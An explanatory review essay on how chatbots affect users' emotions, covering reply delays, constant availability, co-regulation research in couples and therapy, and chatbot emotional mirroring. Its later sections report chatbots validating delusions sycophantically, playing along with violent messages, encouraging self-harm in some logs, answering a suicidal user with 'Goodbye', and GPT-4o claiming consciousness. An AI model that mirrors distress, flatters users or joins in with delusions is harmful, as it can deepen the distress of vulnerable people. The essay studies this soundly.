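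Researchers could test this with existing methods. In *MEM-STRESS* (2026), people rated their mood before and after conversations with a stress-management chatbot while a ring recorded their heart rate. With the standard version, their valence ratings rose by about 0.8 points per session at the start of the study. The researchers did not vary the delay, but they could have done so with the same measurements. In *Beyond the Response*, Elbadawy and Kwon plan to compare a student wellness chatbot with and without a short delay. They plan to measure perceived empathy, responsiveness and engagement, which would leave open whether stressed students feel calmer.

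### Unpredictable waits

The average length of a delay doesn't show how much it varies. Suppose one chatbot always takes 10 seconds to start its reply, while another takes 2 seconds half the time and 18 seconds the other half. Both average 10 seconds, but the standard deviation is 0 for the first and 8 for the second. A user of the first chatbot soon learns when to look back at the screen, while a user of the second can't tell when sending a message whether the wait will be 2 seconds or 18.

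Research on older computer systems supports the distinction. Chen and colleagues cite a 1984 review which found that longer and more variable delays frustrate people and slow them down. Tan and colleagues cite evidence that steady waits let people prepare their next action, and that once people are used to a certain speed, unusually fast or slow responses can reduce their confidence.

The chatbot experiments provide little evidence about the effects of variable delays. Tan and colleagues kept each person's delay roughly constant, and Maslych and colleagues kept the delay constant for each character. Wang and Lo's delayed replies were both slower and less predictable than their instant ones, so the younger adults may have disliked either the slowness or the unpredictability. Researchers would need four groups to separate these effects, with delays that were short and steady, short and variable,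 long and steady, or long and variable.

Outside experiments, some chatbots take longer to answer difficult questions, so the longest pause might follow the message that was hardest to write. A user who doesn't know the reason for the pause could conclude that she has said something wrong. A brief notice that the model is working might prevent this, but the loading icon's poor results in virtual reality are a reason to test the notice first.

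### Help at any hour

People seeking emotional support often wait longest for the conversation to begin. If a woman panics at one in the morning, her friends are asleep and her doctor's office is closed. Without a chatbot, she might panic until dawn, or she might get up, make tea and find that the fear has passed its peak. A chatbot that answers immediately spares her a night of panic, but it also removes the chance to learn that the fear can ease without help.

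*Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studied 18 American adults who already used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. All 18 gave interviews, and eight kept a diary for four weeks. The study is qualitative, so it can show how people experience constant availability but not how common these experiences are or what would have happened without the chatbot.

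Participants valued getting immediate answers. One used the chatbot for questions they would have asked friends who weren't free, and others used it at hours when no therapist was available. Many had gone without therapy because of its cost or long waiting lists, so they often would have had no reply if they hadn't used the chatbot.

But some participants thought the conversations prolonged their distress. One said the chatbot encouraged her to dissect every situation when she "probably could have just moved on a lot faster". Another said its continual questions made her spiral, and that talking to a human therapist later resolved the problem. Sessions in the diaries lasted from 15 minutes to four hours, and some people kept the chatbot open while they cooked or worked. People who felt worse may have talked for longer, so the longer sessions don't prove that the chatbot kept them upset.

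Vecchione and colleagues point out that therapy has intervals between sessions, when people can think over what they heard and practise coping alone. Human conversations also end because someone gets tired or has to leave. With a chatbot, the user has to decide when to stop, at a time when she may be least able to. If the chatbot always helps her before her distress begins to fall, she may also credit it with a recovery that would have happened anyway.

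Infant sleep is a partial parallel. *From ontogenesis to clinical practice* (Anders, 2023) describes decades of filming infants at home at night. Babies who woke and lay quietly often fell asleep again after three to five minutes without their parents knowing, while those who cried usually brought a parent. As infants got older, more of their awakenings were quiet. Infants who had learned to fall asleep by themselves at bedtime were more likely to do so after waking at night.

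This doesn't prove that waiting teaches babies to soothe themselves, since those who cried may have been more upset. *Is 4‐month‐old infants' night waking affected by mothers' responses to them?* (Hazumi, Nakajima and Adachi, 2020), a survey of 663 mothers in Japan, found that infants woke more often if their mothers fed them or checked their nappies immediately. But mothers whose babies wake often may have learned to act quickly. The waits that parents choose are also short. In *Descriptive figures for differences in parenting and infant night-time distress*, parents in London waited 1.7 to 4.4 minutes on average before responding or feeding, depending on the group and the baby's age.

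A direct test with adults would include only people who are upset but not in danger. The chatbot could open immediately for half of them and after ten minutes for the rest, while both groups rated their distress every two minutes. The ratings would show how many people start to calm down before they get a reply, and how many get worse. Repeating the test over several weeks would show whether the wait helps people cope on later nights or just leads them to use another app.

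Companies can give users some time alone without delaying the first reply. Vecchione and colleagues propose letting users set their own stopping points and having the chatbot wind down conversations that become long or repetitive. The woman could then get an answer at one o'clock and, at half past one, a suggestion to put the phone away for a while. No one has yet tested whether that would calm her or feel like a dismissal.

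## When two adults calm each other and when they escalate

Suppose the woman waiting for her biopsy result wakes her sister instead of opening a chatbot. Her sister may be frightened at first, then calm down and help her do the same, so that both get back to sleep. Or her sister's alarm may convince her that the danger is real, and they keep frightening each other until morning. Each sister's emotions follow the other's in both cases, so a researcher who measured only how strong that link was couldn't tell whether the sisters had calmed or escalated.

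### Criteria for co-regulation

Butler and Randall wrote their criteria because psychologists were using the word co-regulation for almost any link between two people's emotions. Under these criteria, each person's emotions must influence the other's, and both people's emotions must rise and fall around a stable level instead of drifting towards an extreme. That level can change with the situation, since a lively game calls for more arousal than a bedtime story. When something upsets one or both people, the emotional swings should shrink until both are back in balance. Butler and Randall (2013), in *Author reply*, call this pattern "coupled dampened oscillations".

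Emotional contagion also links two people's emotions, but it moves them to a new level. If the sister catches the woman's fear and both stay afraid, neither has calmed down. The same is true of couples who answer anger with anger.

In stress buffering, one person calms down faster because someone else is there, although their stress levels do not rise and fall together. A nervous passenger may calm down next to a stranger who is reading a novel and never notices the passenger's fear.

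Comforting someone doesn't automatically count as co-regulation. It may help two people co-regulate, but a researcher has to follow both people's emotions over time to find out.

In 2013, Butler and Randall knew of no conclusive evidence that adults co-regulate in this strict sense. Nearly all the studies of couples had shown only that partners' emotions rise and fall together. In the study that came closest, couples reported their feelings once a day, and those feelings followed cycles of about five days, which is far too slow to show how someone recovers from a shock. Butler and Randall guessed that researchers should look at the 5 to 20 minutes after a stressful event, roughly the length of an emotional episode.

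### A toy model

A simple calculation shows how the partner's reaction can decide whether distress grows or fades. The numbers are invented for illustration:

next distress = 0.9 × distress + 0.3 × partner's expressed distress

partner's expressed distress = m × distress

Zero is the person's settled level. The 0.9 means that a tenth of the distress fades each turn without help, and the 0.3 is how strongly the partner's expression affects the person. The partner's reaction is described by m. At m = 1 the partner expresses as much distress as the person feels, and at a negative m the partner responds to distress with calm. Psychologists call this calm response counter-regulation because it balances the emotion instead of copying it.

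Substituting the second line into the first gives a single multiplier, 0.9 + 0.3m. Distress grows when this multiplier is above 1, which means m is more than a third.

| Partner's reaction | m | Multiplier | Distress after five turns, starting from 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expresses equal distress | 1 | 1.20 | 12.4 |
| Expresses a little distress | 0.2 | 0.96 | 4.1 |
| Expresses none | 0 | 0.90 | 3.0 |
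| Responds with calm | −0.5 | 0.75 | 1.2 |

The partner's expression depends entirely on the person's distress at both m = 1 and m = −0.5, but the first exchange amplifies the distress and the second dampens it. A partner who tracks the person's distress closely can therefore either escalate or calm it.

According to the table, a partner who shows no distress does more good than one who shows a little. This follows from the model's assumptions and isn't a finding about people. In the model, the partner's distress can only add to distress, so it leaves out any relief from feeling understood. It also leaves out the harm a blank face can do, which the still-face experiments demonstrated in infants.

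Stress buffering would lower the 0.9 instead. If the sister expressed no distress but her presence lowered the 0.9 to 0.8, the woman's distress would fall from 5 to 1.6 in five turns, compared with 3.0 if the sister had no effect. A sister with m = −1/3 who left the 0.9 unchanged would produce the same fall, because 0.9 − 0.1 is also 0.8. A researcher who had only the woman's ratings therefore couldn't distinguish buffering from counter-regulation and would have to record the sister's emotions as well.

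### Coupled oscillators

The toy model treats the partner as a simple reflex, but real partners have moods of their own, and emotions often overshoot and swing back. To describe this, researchers borrow the mathematics of two weights that hang on springs and tug at each other. For a woman talking to her husband, the equation looks like this:

her acceleration = −k × her distance − d × her speed + c × his distance + e × his speed

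Distance is how far her emotion is from its usual level, speed is how fast it is changing, and acceleration is how fast that speed is changing. A larger k means her emotion returns more strongly towards its usual level, so it swings more quickly. Her swings shrink over time if d is positive and grow if it is negative. The constants c and e describe how much his emotion affects hers. His equation has the same form.

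Researchers estimate these values from repeated measurements of both people. Couples can watch a video of their conversation and rate how they felt at each moment, or researchers can record bodily signals. *Assessing cross-partner associations in physiological responses via coupled oscillator models* (2011) applied the model to heart rate and breathing, and *Close TIES in relationships* applied it to skin conductance and heart rhythm, measured every ten seconds while 53 couples talked.

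Two adults are co-regulating when their emotions influence each other and return to balance. If the emotional swings grow instead, researchers call this codysregulation or co-agitation.

In the usual version of the model, these values stay constant throughout the recording. If a couple quarrel for five minutes and then make up, the model may therefore produce an average that describes neither half of the conversation.

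### Couples

In *Distinguishing emotional coregulation from codysregulation* (2015), Reed, Barnard and Butler used a coupled oscillator model to study 39 heterosexual couples discussing their shared lifestyle choices. As they expected, the pattern depended on the partners' weight. When both partners had a healthy weight, or only the man was overweight, the couple's emotions returned towards balance. When both were overweight, or only the woman was, their emotional swings grew.

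The study shows that linked emotions can accompany either calming or escalation, but it is weak evidence about weight because the four groups averaged about ten couples each. Talking about lifestyle is also likely to be more uncomfortable for people who worry about their weight, so the couples might have divided differently if they had talked about money.

In another study that used the oscillator model, couples reported more unhealthy behaviour if either partner's emotional swings tended to grow during a conversation. The model accounted for 17% of the variation in that behaviour. A simpler model, which did not separate shrinking from growing swings, showed no relationship. This is a correlation, so unhealthy habits could equally make conversations more tense.

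Two people's heart rhythms can affect each other without calming either person. In *Dynamical Cardiovascular Synchrony in Patient-caregiver Dyads Affected by Cancer*, Tsai, Moulder and colleagues (2026) timed every heartbeat of 134 people with colorectal cancer and the relatives who cared for them. Each pair rested, went through a stressful scenario, took turns giving a speech, and rested again. Patients' and caregivers' heart rhythms affected each other in every phase, and the effect was stronger in whoever was speaking. Overall, though, there was no statistical support for either co-regulation or co-agitation. Graphs suggested that the swings in heart rhythm shrank more during the speeches, but this was only a description of the curves.

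In ordinary life, a closer link may even be a bad sign. Saxbe and Repetti (2010), in *For Better or Worse?*, studied 30 married couples who had children and both worked full time. On three weekdays, husbands and wives rated their mood and collected saliva four times a day: on waking, before lunch, before leaving work and at bedtime. The saliva was used to measure cortisol, a hormone that rises under stress and normally falls during the day. After accounting for this daily fall, Saxbe and Repetti tested whether one partner's cortisol was higher than usual when the other's was.

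A wife's cortisol predicted her husband's with a coefficient of 0.28, and his predicted hers with a coefficient of 0.16. The more satisfied spouses were with their marriage, the less their partner's cortisol predicted their own. The coefficient fell by 0.07 for each standard deviation of the husband's satisfaction and by 0.05 for each standard deviation of the wife's. Partners' bad moods were also linked, but their good moods were not.

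The link appeared only in the samples from home, where the coefficients were 0.42 and 0.18. At work, both were close to zero. Partners may have affected each other when they were together, or they may have reacted to the same things, such as a child who wouldn't go to bed.

Four samples a day can't show whether an evening's tension faded or grew, so this study doesn't meet the strict criteria for coregulation, even though its title uses the word. Butler and Randall think it may have captured mutual escalation in unhappy couples. *Synchrony of diurnal cortisol pattern in couples* partly supports this. Among 19 couples, the rise in cortisol after waking was linked between partners only in those who reported a lot of strain and disagreement, although how fast it fell during the day was linked more generally.

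Saxbe and Repetti suggest why happier couples might be less closely linked. If one partner gets worked up and the other stays calm enough to soothe them, their physiological states will diverge for a while. A measure based on similarity would give this couple a low score when one partner is helping the other most.

### Therapists and clients

Therapists are a useful comparison for chatbots because their job is to help upset clients, who aren't expected to look after them in return. Researchers analysed 227 recorded sessions of motivational interviewing, in which a therapist helps clients find their own reasons to change a habit. They used the pitch of each person's voice to measure arousal. As clients became more emotionally changeable over a session, therapists became less so.

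The influence went both ways. When the therapist's arousal changed more, the client's tendency to become more aroused slowed, and when the client's arousal changed more, the therapist's tendency to become less aroused slowed. This is closer to co-regulation than the cortisol results, because each person seems to have limited changes in the other's arousal. But pitch is an imperfect measure of emotion, since it also rises when people ask questions or stress a word.

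*Intrapersonal and Interpersonal Vocal Affect Dynamics During Psychotherapy* (2021) followed 30 clients and 24 therapists through 279 sessions. Each person's vocal arousal tended to return to its own baseline and to move towards the other person's. Therapists' arousal also drew clients back towards the clients' own baseline. Clients rated their well-being before and after each session, and sessions with more of this mutual dampening had better outcomes.

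Over the course of treatment, dampening between therapist and client decreased while dampening within each person increased, as would be expected if clients were learning to settle without help. The study had no untreated group, so clients may have become less distressed with time alone. Chatbot researchers could look for the same shift in users who return for months.

It also matters who moves towards whose level. *Dampening versus amplification* (2025) analysed 137 sessions between 30 clients with depression and nine therapists. Sessions went better when clients moved towards the therapist's level of arousal, but not when therapists moved towards the client's. The benefit appeared mainly in sessions where the client's arousal fell overall. Moving towards someone else's level probably helps only if that person is in a better state.

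Matching alone has been linked to worse outcomes. *The Self and Its Intersubjective Synchrony in Psychotherapy* reviews studies that measured how closely therapists' and patients' pitch moved together. In one, patients rated the relationship lower when there was more therapist-led matching, and their depressive symptoms were worse when therapists followed the patients' shifts in pitch. In another, closer matching went with more severe social anxiety. Therapists may have followed their most unwell patients more closely, so matching may not have caused the worse symptoms. Similarly, infants' very close coordination with a caregiver may be a sign of vigilance.

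*Clients' Emotional Experience as a Dynamic Context for Client–Therapist Physiological Synchrony* compared respiratory sinus arrhythmia, the heart measure used in many still-face studies, in 28 clients with depression and their therapists. One person's measure rose as the other's fell more often when clients were working through an emotion productively than when they were stuck or holding back. This fits the argument in *Synchrony in Psychotherapy* that a therapist who becomes as upset as the patient is no help, and that therapists do better to find a response that complements the patient's.

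None of these studies randomly assigned therapists to match their clients or stay calm, so none can establish which response calms people. But together they make it hard to defend similarity as a goal in itself.

### Holding hands under threat

A better-controlled set of experiments tested whether another person's touch makes a threat less upsetting. For *Lending a Hand*, Coan, Schaefer and Davidson recruited 16 women with very happy marriages. Each woman lay in a brain scanner with electrodes on her ankle. A red X meant a 20% chance of an electric shock, and a blue O meant no shock. She did one set of trials holding her husband's hand, one holding the hand of a male experimenter she couldn't see, and one holding no hand. The order of the sets varied.

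The women found the experience less unpleasant when they held their husband's hand than when they held the stranger's or no hand. They also felt somewhat less agitated holding either hand than holding none, though chance could explain those differences. Holding their husband's hand reduced the brain's response to the threat in several regions, and holding the stranger's reduced it in fewer. The happier a woman was in her marriage, the smaller the response in three regions, but only while she held her husband's hand.

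Coan, Beckes and colleagues (2017), in *Relationship status and perceived support in the social regulation of neural responses*, repeated the experiment with 110 men and women. Each brought a partner of the opposite sex, either a friend, a date, someone they lived with or a spouse. This much larger study confirmed less of the original result than its summary suggests. On a nine-point scale of negative feeling, people averaged 5.0 when holding their partner's hand, 5.3 when alone and 5.9 when holding a stranger's hand. The difference between holding a partner's hand and being alone could be due to chance (p = .08), and agitation was almost the same in all three conditions.

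Holding a stranger's hand made people feel worse than being alone did, and it didn't reduce their brains' response to the threat. Holding a partner's hand reduced that response in two brain regions. Friends helped as much as spouses, so the kind of relationship seems to matter less than familiarity. People who believed they could count on others for support showed a smaller brain response while holding their partner's hand, but this belief had no detectable effect on how much better holding hands made them feel.

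These experiments recorded only the person facing the shock, so they can't show whether the two people regulated each other. They are evidence for stress buffering, though the evidence for an effect on feelings is modest. In a related experiment, women in long-term relationships reported less pain from a stimulus when they looked at photographs of their partners than when they looked at photographs of a stranger or an object. A photograph can't respond, so some of the comfort people get from each other doesn't depend on contingent responses.

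### Whether a chatbot can co-regulate

Researchers can measure a chatbot's influence on a user by randomly assigning different replies and recording how the user feels afterwards. They can measure the user's influence on the chatbot by scoring the emotional tone of its replies. A chat can therefore show influence in both directions, at least in expressed emotion, which Butler and Randall accept as one measure.

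Their definition also requires the link to help both partners stay stable, but it is unclear what that would mean for a chatbot. A chatbot has no heart rate or stress hormones that could return to normal. Its tone may become even again after an alarming message, but tone is a property of the text it produces. Researchers have no accepted way to tell whether a language model has feelings that a user could upset or soothe.

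Stress buffering is a better description because it requires only that the user settle faster, but it doesn't fit perfectly. In Butler and Randall's account, the two people's emotions don't move together during buffering, whereas a chatbot's tone often changes with the user's. A chatbot that became gentler as a user became more frightened would be more like the therapist who responds with calm than the passenger reading a novel.

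People who think only the user's side matters can reply that this is a dispute over a word. The woman with the biopsy wants to stop panicking, and she gains nothing from a chatbot that has to recover too. Clinics also judge therapy by whether the client improves, not by the therapist's heart rate. In a marriage, the partner's stability matters because supporting someone can wear the other person out. If chatbots don't wear out in this way, users can get help without exhausting anyone, and the sister can sleep.

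This reply is largely right about how to judge whether a chatbot helps, because a user's recovery is worth measuring whatever psychologists call it. But the missing half of co-regulation may still affect the user. If the sister is frightened at first and then calms down, the woman has some reason to think the danger is smaller than it seemed. A chatbot's calm may be less convincing if she believes it would have sounded calm whatever she told it. People may also calm themselves by looking after someone else, and a chatbot gives them little chance to do that.

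The user's side of the conversation also can't be understood without the chatbot's replies. In the toy model, m determines whether distress fades or grows. A researcher can estimate m from the tone of the text without assuming that the chatbot feels anything.

Researchers could test what kind of help a chatbot gives by adapting a design that Butler and Randall recommend for couples, in which people face stress with a close partner, with a stranger and alone. After the same stressful task, participants would chat with a friend, a stranger or a chatbot, or wait alone, and rate their distress every two minutes for 20 minutes. Another group could get calm replies written to someone else, as in the replay procedure, to show how much of any benefit comes from the chatbot's calm presence alone.

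## When a chatbot reflects the user's emotion

In the toy model, a person's distress grows when their partner shows as much distress as they feel, and fades when the partner responds calmly. A chatbot can respond in either way. Its tone tends to follow the user's, even without instructions to do so, because of how developers build language models.

### Where the tone comes from

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes how training and context shape a chatbot's replies. Developers first train a model on a huge amount of human writing. People often answer excitement with excitement and bad news with sympathy, so a model that predicts human dialogue well will tend to do the same.

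Developers adjust the model using people's ratings of its replies. Raters tend to like replies that validate them, so the model learns to validate users more. The ratings can also give a chatbot a positive bias, so it may echo a user's sadness while sounding more hopeful than the user.

Some chatbot tests reward closely matching the user's emotion. *LikeBench* (2025), which scores how likeable chatbots are, includes a user who has just got into MIT. It gives top marks to a reply with "perfect emotional mirroring" and a lower score to a warm reply that is slightly more measured than the user. A chatbot tuned to this test would mirror users more.

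Earlier messages also influence the chatbot's tone. A user's panicked wording stays in the context and makes panicked wording more likely in the reply. The chatbot's earlier replies have the same effect, so one alarmed answer can lead to another.

A company can weaken or strengthen a chatbot's tendency to reflect the user's emotion with a short instruction. In an example from *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025), a user gushed that the chatbot was amazing. When instructed to be emotional, the model replied that its heart was fluttering. When instructed to be calm, it thanked the user and asked what they needed help with.

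### Naming a feeling and adopting its tone

A reply can acknowledge an emotion without sounding emotional. Suppose the woman waiting for her biopsy result writes, "I can't stop shaking. What if it's cancer?" These four replies differ in whether they name her fear and whether they sound afraid.

| Reply | Names the fear | Sounds afraid |
|---|---|---|
| "That sounds frightening. What has the doctor told you so far?" | Yes | No |
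| "Oh no, this is awful! How can they make you wait?!" | No | Yes |
| "You must be terrified! I'm scared for you too!" | Yes | Yes |
| "Results usually arrive in the morning." | No | No |

The first reply comes closest to marked mirroring, since it is plainly about her fear and the chatbot's tone stays even. The third might make her feel understood, but it also suggests there is good reason to panic.

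The difference is harder to see with milder emotions. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented across perception, cognition, and interaction* (2026) gives the example of a user disappointed that her boyfriend has cancelled a date. The benchmark penalises a reply that tells her to stay positive and rewards one that says the letdown "really stings". The second reply names the feeling and matches her subdued tone, and it probably does no harm. The benchmark requires more than simple mirroring, but this example doesn't show how it would score a frightened reply to a frightened user.

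People who respond with empathy don't seem to repeat much of what they hear. In *The Mirror Effect*, Acevedo Diaz, Margondai and colleagues (2026) analysed 76,497 pairs of consecutive turns from conversations about emotional experiences. On average, the two turns shared only 4.8% of their content words, and at least half of the pairs shared none. The paper calls the second speaker an AI system, but the conversations were between people.

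Acevedo Diaz and colleagues emphasize grammar more than word overlap, reporting that the turns were 67.2% similar in grammar. They argue that users feel understood because they see their own sentence structure reflected back, but they didn't measure how people felt. Their measure compares how often each turn uses nouns, verbs and other kinds of word, and any two ordinary English sentences would score fairly high. To show mirroring, they would have to compare these scores with those of randomly paired turns. These problems make the word overlap the more useful result.

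### Thirty thousand screenshots

Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025), in *Illusions of Intimacy*, looked for emotional mirroring in over 30,000 exchanges with companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI. Reddit users had posted the exchanges as screenshots in 2022 and 2023. One program extracted the text, and another scored each turn from 0 to 1 for eight emotions: joy, sadness, anger, fear, disgust, surprise, love and optimism.

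The strongest emotion in the chatbot's reply matched the strongest emotion in the user's message much more often than expected by chance. The similarity between their emotion scores averaged 0.46, where 1 means the same mix of emotions and 0 means no overlap. Chu and colleagues compared this average with zero, which is too easy a test because the similarity can't be negative. In a better test, they compared real exchanges with randomly paired users and chatbots and found that emotions followed a more similar course in the real exchanges.

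The chatbots mirrored joy more than sadness, anger or fear. When a user's joy score was higher by a given amount, the chatbot's was higher by about 33% of that amount. The figure was 17% for sadness, 11% for anger and 9% for fear. Overall, chatbots expressed more joy, optimism and sadness than users did, and less anger and disgust.

Chu and colleagues also examined the first turn in which a user expressed a strong emotion. The chatbot's score for that emotion then rose above its average, which they interpret as amplification. But a reply can be angrier than usual for the chatbot and still much calmer than the user's message. The scores also don't separate naming an emotion from adopting it, so "that sounds frightening" could count as fear.

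About 27% of the exchanges contained language that a moderation program rated as highly likely to be harassing, violent, sexual or about self-harm. A language model classified the chatbots' replies to these messages. The chatbots played along with 60 to 70% of the violent and sexual messages and about 45% of the harassing ones. They refused or deflected fewer than 10%. When one user swore at a chatbot, it described itself screaming in rage, then asked in capital letters what the user's problem was.

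When users mentioned harming themselves, about 12% of replies were polite refusals and 27% were incoherent or gave no real answer. One user wrote of planning to end their life that night, and the chatbot replied, "Goodbye", which was a terrible answer even though it showed no panic. The percentages are rough because a language model labeled the replies, and its labels were right for only 61% of those that people checked. Some of the violence was also role-play, and those users may have wanted the chatbot to play along.

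The study's main weakness is that users chose which screenshots to post. People have little reason to share a conversation that was dull or that calmed them down. Reddit readers often found the harmful replies funny, which would encourage users to post more of them. So the results can't show how often chatbots behave this way in ordinary use. The screenshots also averaged only five or six turns, came from models much older than today's, and didn't show how the user felt afterwards.

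### Following the user while staying more positive

In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025) had 334 people discuss three topics with GPT-4 for about five minutes each. The topics ranged from gratitude to guilt and depression. Another 193 people wrote alone about the same kinds of topic, spending about a minute on each. Everyone rated their happiness after each topic.

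The researchers also had GPT-4 score the tone of each side from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive). The chatbot's tone in a conversation roughly followed the formula

chatbot's tone = 3.9 + 0.59 × user's tone

The chatbot became gloomier with gloomy users, but it stayed more positive than they were. Its tone would be about 5.1 with a user whose tone averaged 2, and about 8.6 with a user whose tone averaged 8.

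For nine of the twelve topics, people were happier after talking to the chatbot than after writing alone, and the differences were largest for unpleasant topics. In conversations about unpleasant topics, users' tone became more positive by nearly a point per exchange. Their tone also depended more on the chatbot's last message than it did in conversations about pleasant topics. Heffner and colleagues conclude that users gradually adopted the chatbot's positive tone.

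This is plausible, but some of the rise would probably have happened anyway. In the first message, people answered a question such as when they had felt very low, so later messages had more room to become positive than negative. The researchers didn't vary how closely the chatbot mirrored people, so they can't separate the effect of mirroring from that of its positive tone or of simply having a conversation. The writing group was also younger on average and had a higher proportion of women, although the result held after statistical corrections for both.

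*Emotional Coregulation in Close Relationships with AI Agents* (2026) surveyed 48 people who had a friendship or romance with ChatGPT or Replika. They reported a similar mixture of contagion, in which they and the chatbot seemed to share emotions, and counter-regulation, in which the chatbot balanced their emotions. They also said the conversations increased their pleasant feelings and reduced their unpleasant ones. Counter-regulation emerged as a key factor in this improvement for users of both chatbots.

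These answers show that some users notice both kinds of response and associate the balancing kind with feeling better, but not that it caused the improvement. Someone who leaves a conversation happier may conclude that the chatbot must have balanced their emotions. The survey may also have missed people who stopped using a chatbot because it upset them.

The survey included only 48 people, so it could easily miss real effects. A simple correlation would have to reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant. The survey found no link between feeling better and how human the chatbot seemed, but this is weak evidence that none exists. But the result on counter-regulation agrees with the therapy studies, in which clients did better when they moved towards the therapist's level of arousal than when the therapist moved towards theirs.

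### When the chatbot misreads the emotion

A chatbot that mirrors the wrong emotion can be worse than one that doesn't mirror at all. *Embodied Empathy* (Ye, Phang and colleagues, 2026) tested an app with two animated figures, a therapist and a child resembling the user's younger self. A program identified the emotion in the user's text. The child was supposed to mirror that emotion, while the therapist responded calmly to unpleasant ones. However, one illustration in the paper shows both figures looking sad.

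Sixteen adults used the app for eight days. Some said the child's expression matched their mood and made them want to keep talking. Others saw it react when they had written something neutral. One found its sudden pose of intense fear "weird and unexpected". Participants pointed out that someone who was only mildly worried could find it jarring to see their childhood self panic.

The program had identified emotions correctly about 95% of the time in earlier tests, so high accuracy on test data doesn't prevent such moments. It also sorted emotions into a few basic types, and the animation could show the right type at the wrong strength. Ye and colleagues suggest softer expressions and a button for users to report a mismatch. Every participant used the mirroring version, so the study can't show whether the app would have worked better without mirroring.

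The strength of users' feelings was also the main problem for PAIR, the companion agent that estimated feelings from text. Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) report in *PAIR* that it underestimated users' arousal by 1.1 points on a nine-point scale after conversations. A simple word list did worse, and its arousal estimates were almost unrelated to users' own ratings. Researchers who measure mirroring from text should therefore trust their results for valence more than those for arousal.

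PAIR set a target emotional state and adjusted its voice, background colour and avatar's pulse to suit, rather than relying on copying the user. If the target was calmer, the avatar pulsed more slowly. The study changed all these features together, so it can't show whether the slower pulse helped calm anyone.

### Spirals in long conversations

Dohnány and colleagues argue that matching can become a loop in which a user expresses a distorted belief, the chatbot validates it, and the user returns with more conviction. Moods could escalate in the same way. Suppose a man who has hardly slept for three nights tells a chatbot that his invention will change the world. A reply that matches his excitement may encourage him to send a more excited message, which gets an even more excited reply.

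Mania is a particular concern because the feeling that needs to settle can be pleasant. The chatbots in the screenshots followed joy more closely than any other emotion, and LikeBench marks a chatbot down for being more measured than an excited user. Matching excitement suits someone who has just got into university, but it could keep the sleepless man awake. A paranoid or despairing user would also need a chatbot that doesn't copy their emotion, but copying fear or hopelessness is easier to recognise as a problem.

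Much of the evidence that this happens comes from individual cases. According to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), the Human Line Project, a support organisation, has documented almost 300 people who became highly confident in outlandish beliefs during long chatbot conversations. Two psychiatrists who wrote with Dohnány have seen similar patterns in patients with emerging psychosis and mania. These cases show that a chatbot can be closely involved in an episode, but they can't show how common this is or whether the person would have become ill anyway.

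In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied more than 391,000 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. When users mentioned suicidal thoughts, the chatbots often acknowledged their feelings, but in a few cases encouraged self-harm. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases. The researchers chose logs that showed signs of delusion, so these rates don't apply to users in general.

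Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used nearly the same collection of messages to study who influenced whom. A language model labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion. Chatbots did so in 28.6% of their messages and users in 15.3% of theirs. The researchers then estimated how much each delusional message raised the chance of later ones, and how quickly this influence faded:

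influence after t turns = starting strength × 0.5^(t / half-life)

A user's delusional message influenced the chatbot strongly at first, with a strength of 5.68, but this fell to about 0.06 after three turns. The chatbot's influence on the user started lower, at 1.25, but faded more slowly, to about 0.10 after three turns. The table shows how quickly each kind of influence faded and its average size once repeated messages had built up. The last column is in log-odds, where an increase of 0.69 doubles the odds of a delusional message.

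| Influence | Half-life in turns | Average increase in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 2.5 | 1.09 |
| User on their own later messages | 2.4 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on user | 0.8 | 0.38 |
| User on chatbot (mirroring) | 0.5 | 0.24 |

Mirroring had a strong influence at first but the smallest influence on average. Once a chatbot had joined in, its own earlier messages had the most influence on whether it continued.

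A model in which chatbots influenced users fit the messages better than one without that influence. This is better evidence than a case report, but something outside the chat, such as several nights without sleep, could still have driven what both the user and the chatbot wrote. The labels were imperfect, and they recorded beliefs rather than moods. A message could endorse or reject a delusion whether it was calm or frantic.

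Simulations let researchers control what happens, but they replace the person with a language model. Dohnány and colleagues ran 300 conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a worker whose team hadn't invited them to lunch, and another played a chatbot with one of six styles, from encouraging paranoia to asking questions. When either side expressed more paranoia, the other's next message tended to express more too. But the researchers had told some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia, and a language model may be easier to sway than a person.

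Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 810 simulated conversations with nine chatbots for *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health interactions*. The simulated users had conditions such as depression, psychosis or mania. Another model rated how concerning each reply was, and its ratings agreed with clinicians' about as well as the clinicians agreed with one another. The replies became more concerning as conversations went on, fastest with mania and psychosis and more slowly with depression.

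The test's design caused some of this increase. The simulated user's task was to provoke a harmful reply, and the conversation could stop once the user succeeded, so many conversations would end at their worst point. The differences between conditions and between chatbots are more informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest scores and Grok 4 the highest. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok.

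Graders in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) saw a similar improvement. They described GPT-4o as claiming to be conscious and telling a user to "stay with me", while GPT-5 often calmed the conversation down, though it sometimes kept entertaining the user's ideas. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested chatbots on real conversation histories from 18 people who reported delusional spirals, and found that newer chatbots still showed behaviours linked to these spirals. Using real histories avoids the problem of an artificial user, but it can't show how those people would have responded to the new replies.

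No experiment has tested whether a chatbot's mirroring makes mania, paranoia or despair worse in people, and Mehta and colleagues point out that deliberately encouraging delusions would be unethical. In the closest experiment, by Heffner and colleagues, people's tone became more positive, but the participants came from the general public and talked for only a few minutes. There is good evidence that chatbots have joined in with delusions, and some evidence that their replies helped sustain them. There is only weak evidence that an emotional tone helps sustain delusions separately from agreement with the user's beliefs.

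Researchers could safely study tone in people with everyday worries. One chatbot would name the worry calmly and another would sound worried too. Both would give the same information and agree with the user equally often. If the worried tone kept people upset for longer, that would support the theory, though it wouldn't show what happens to someone with mania after hundreds of messages.

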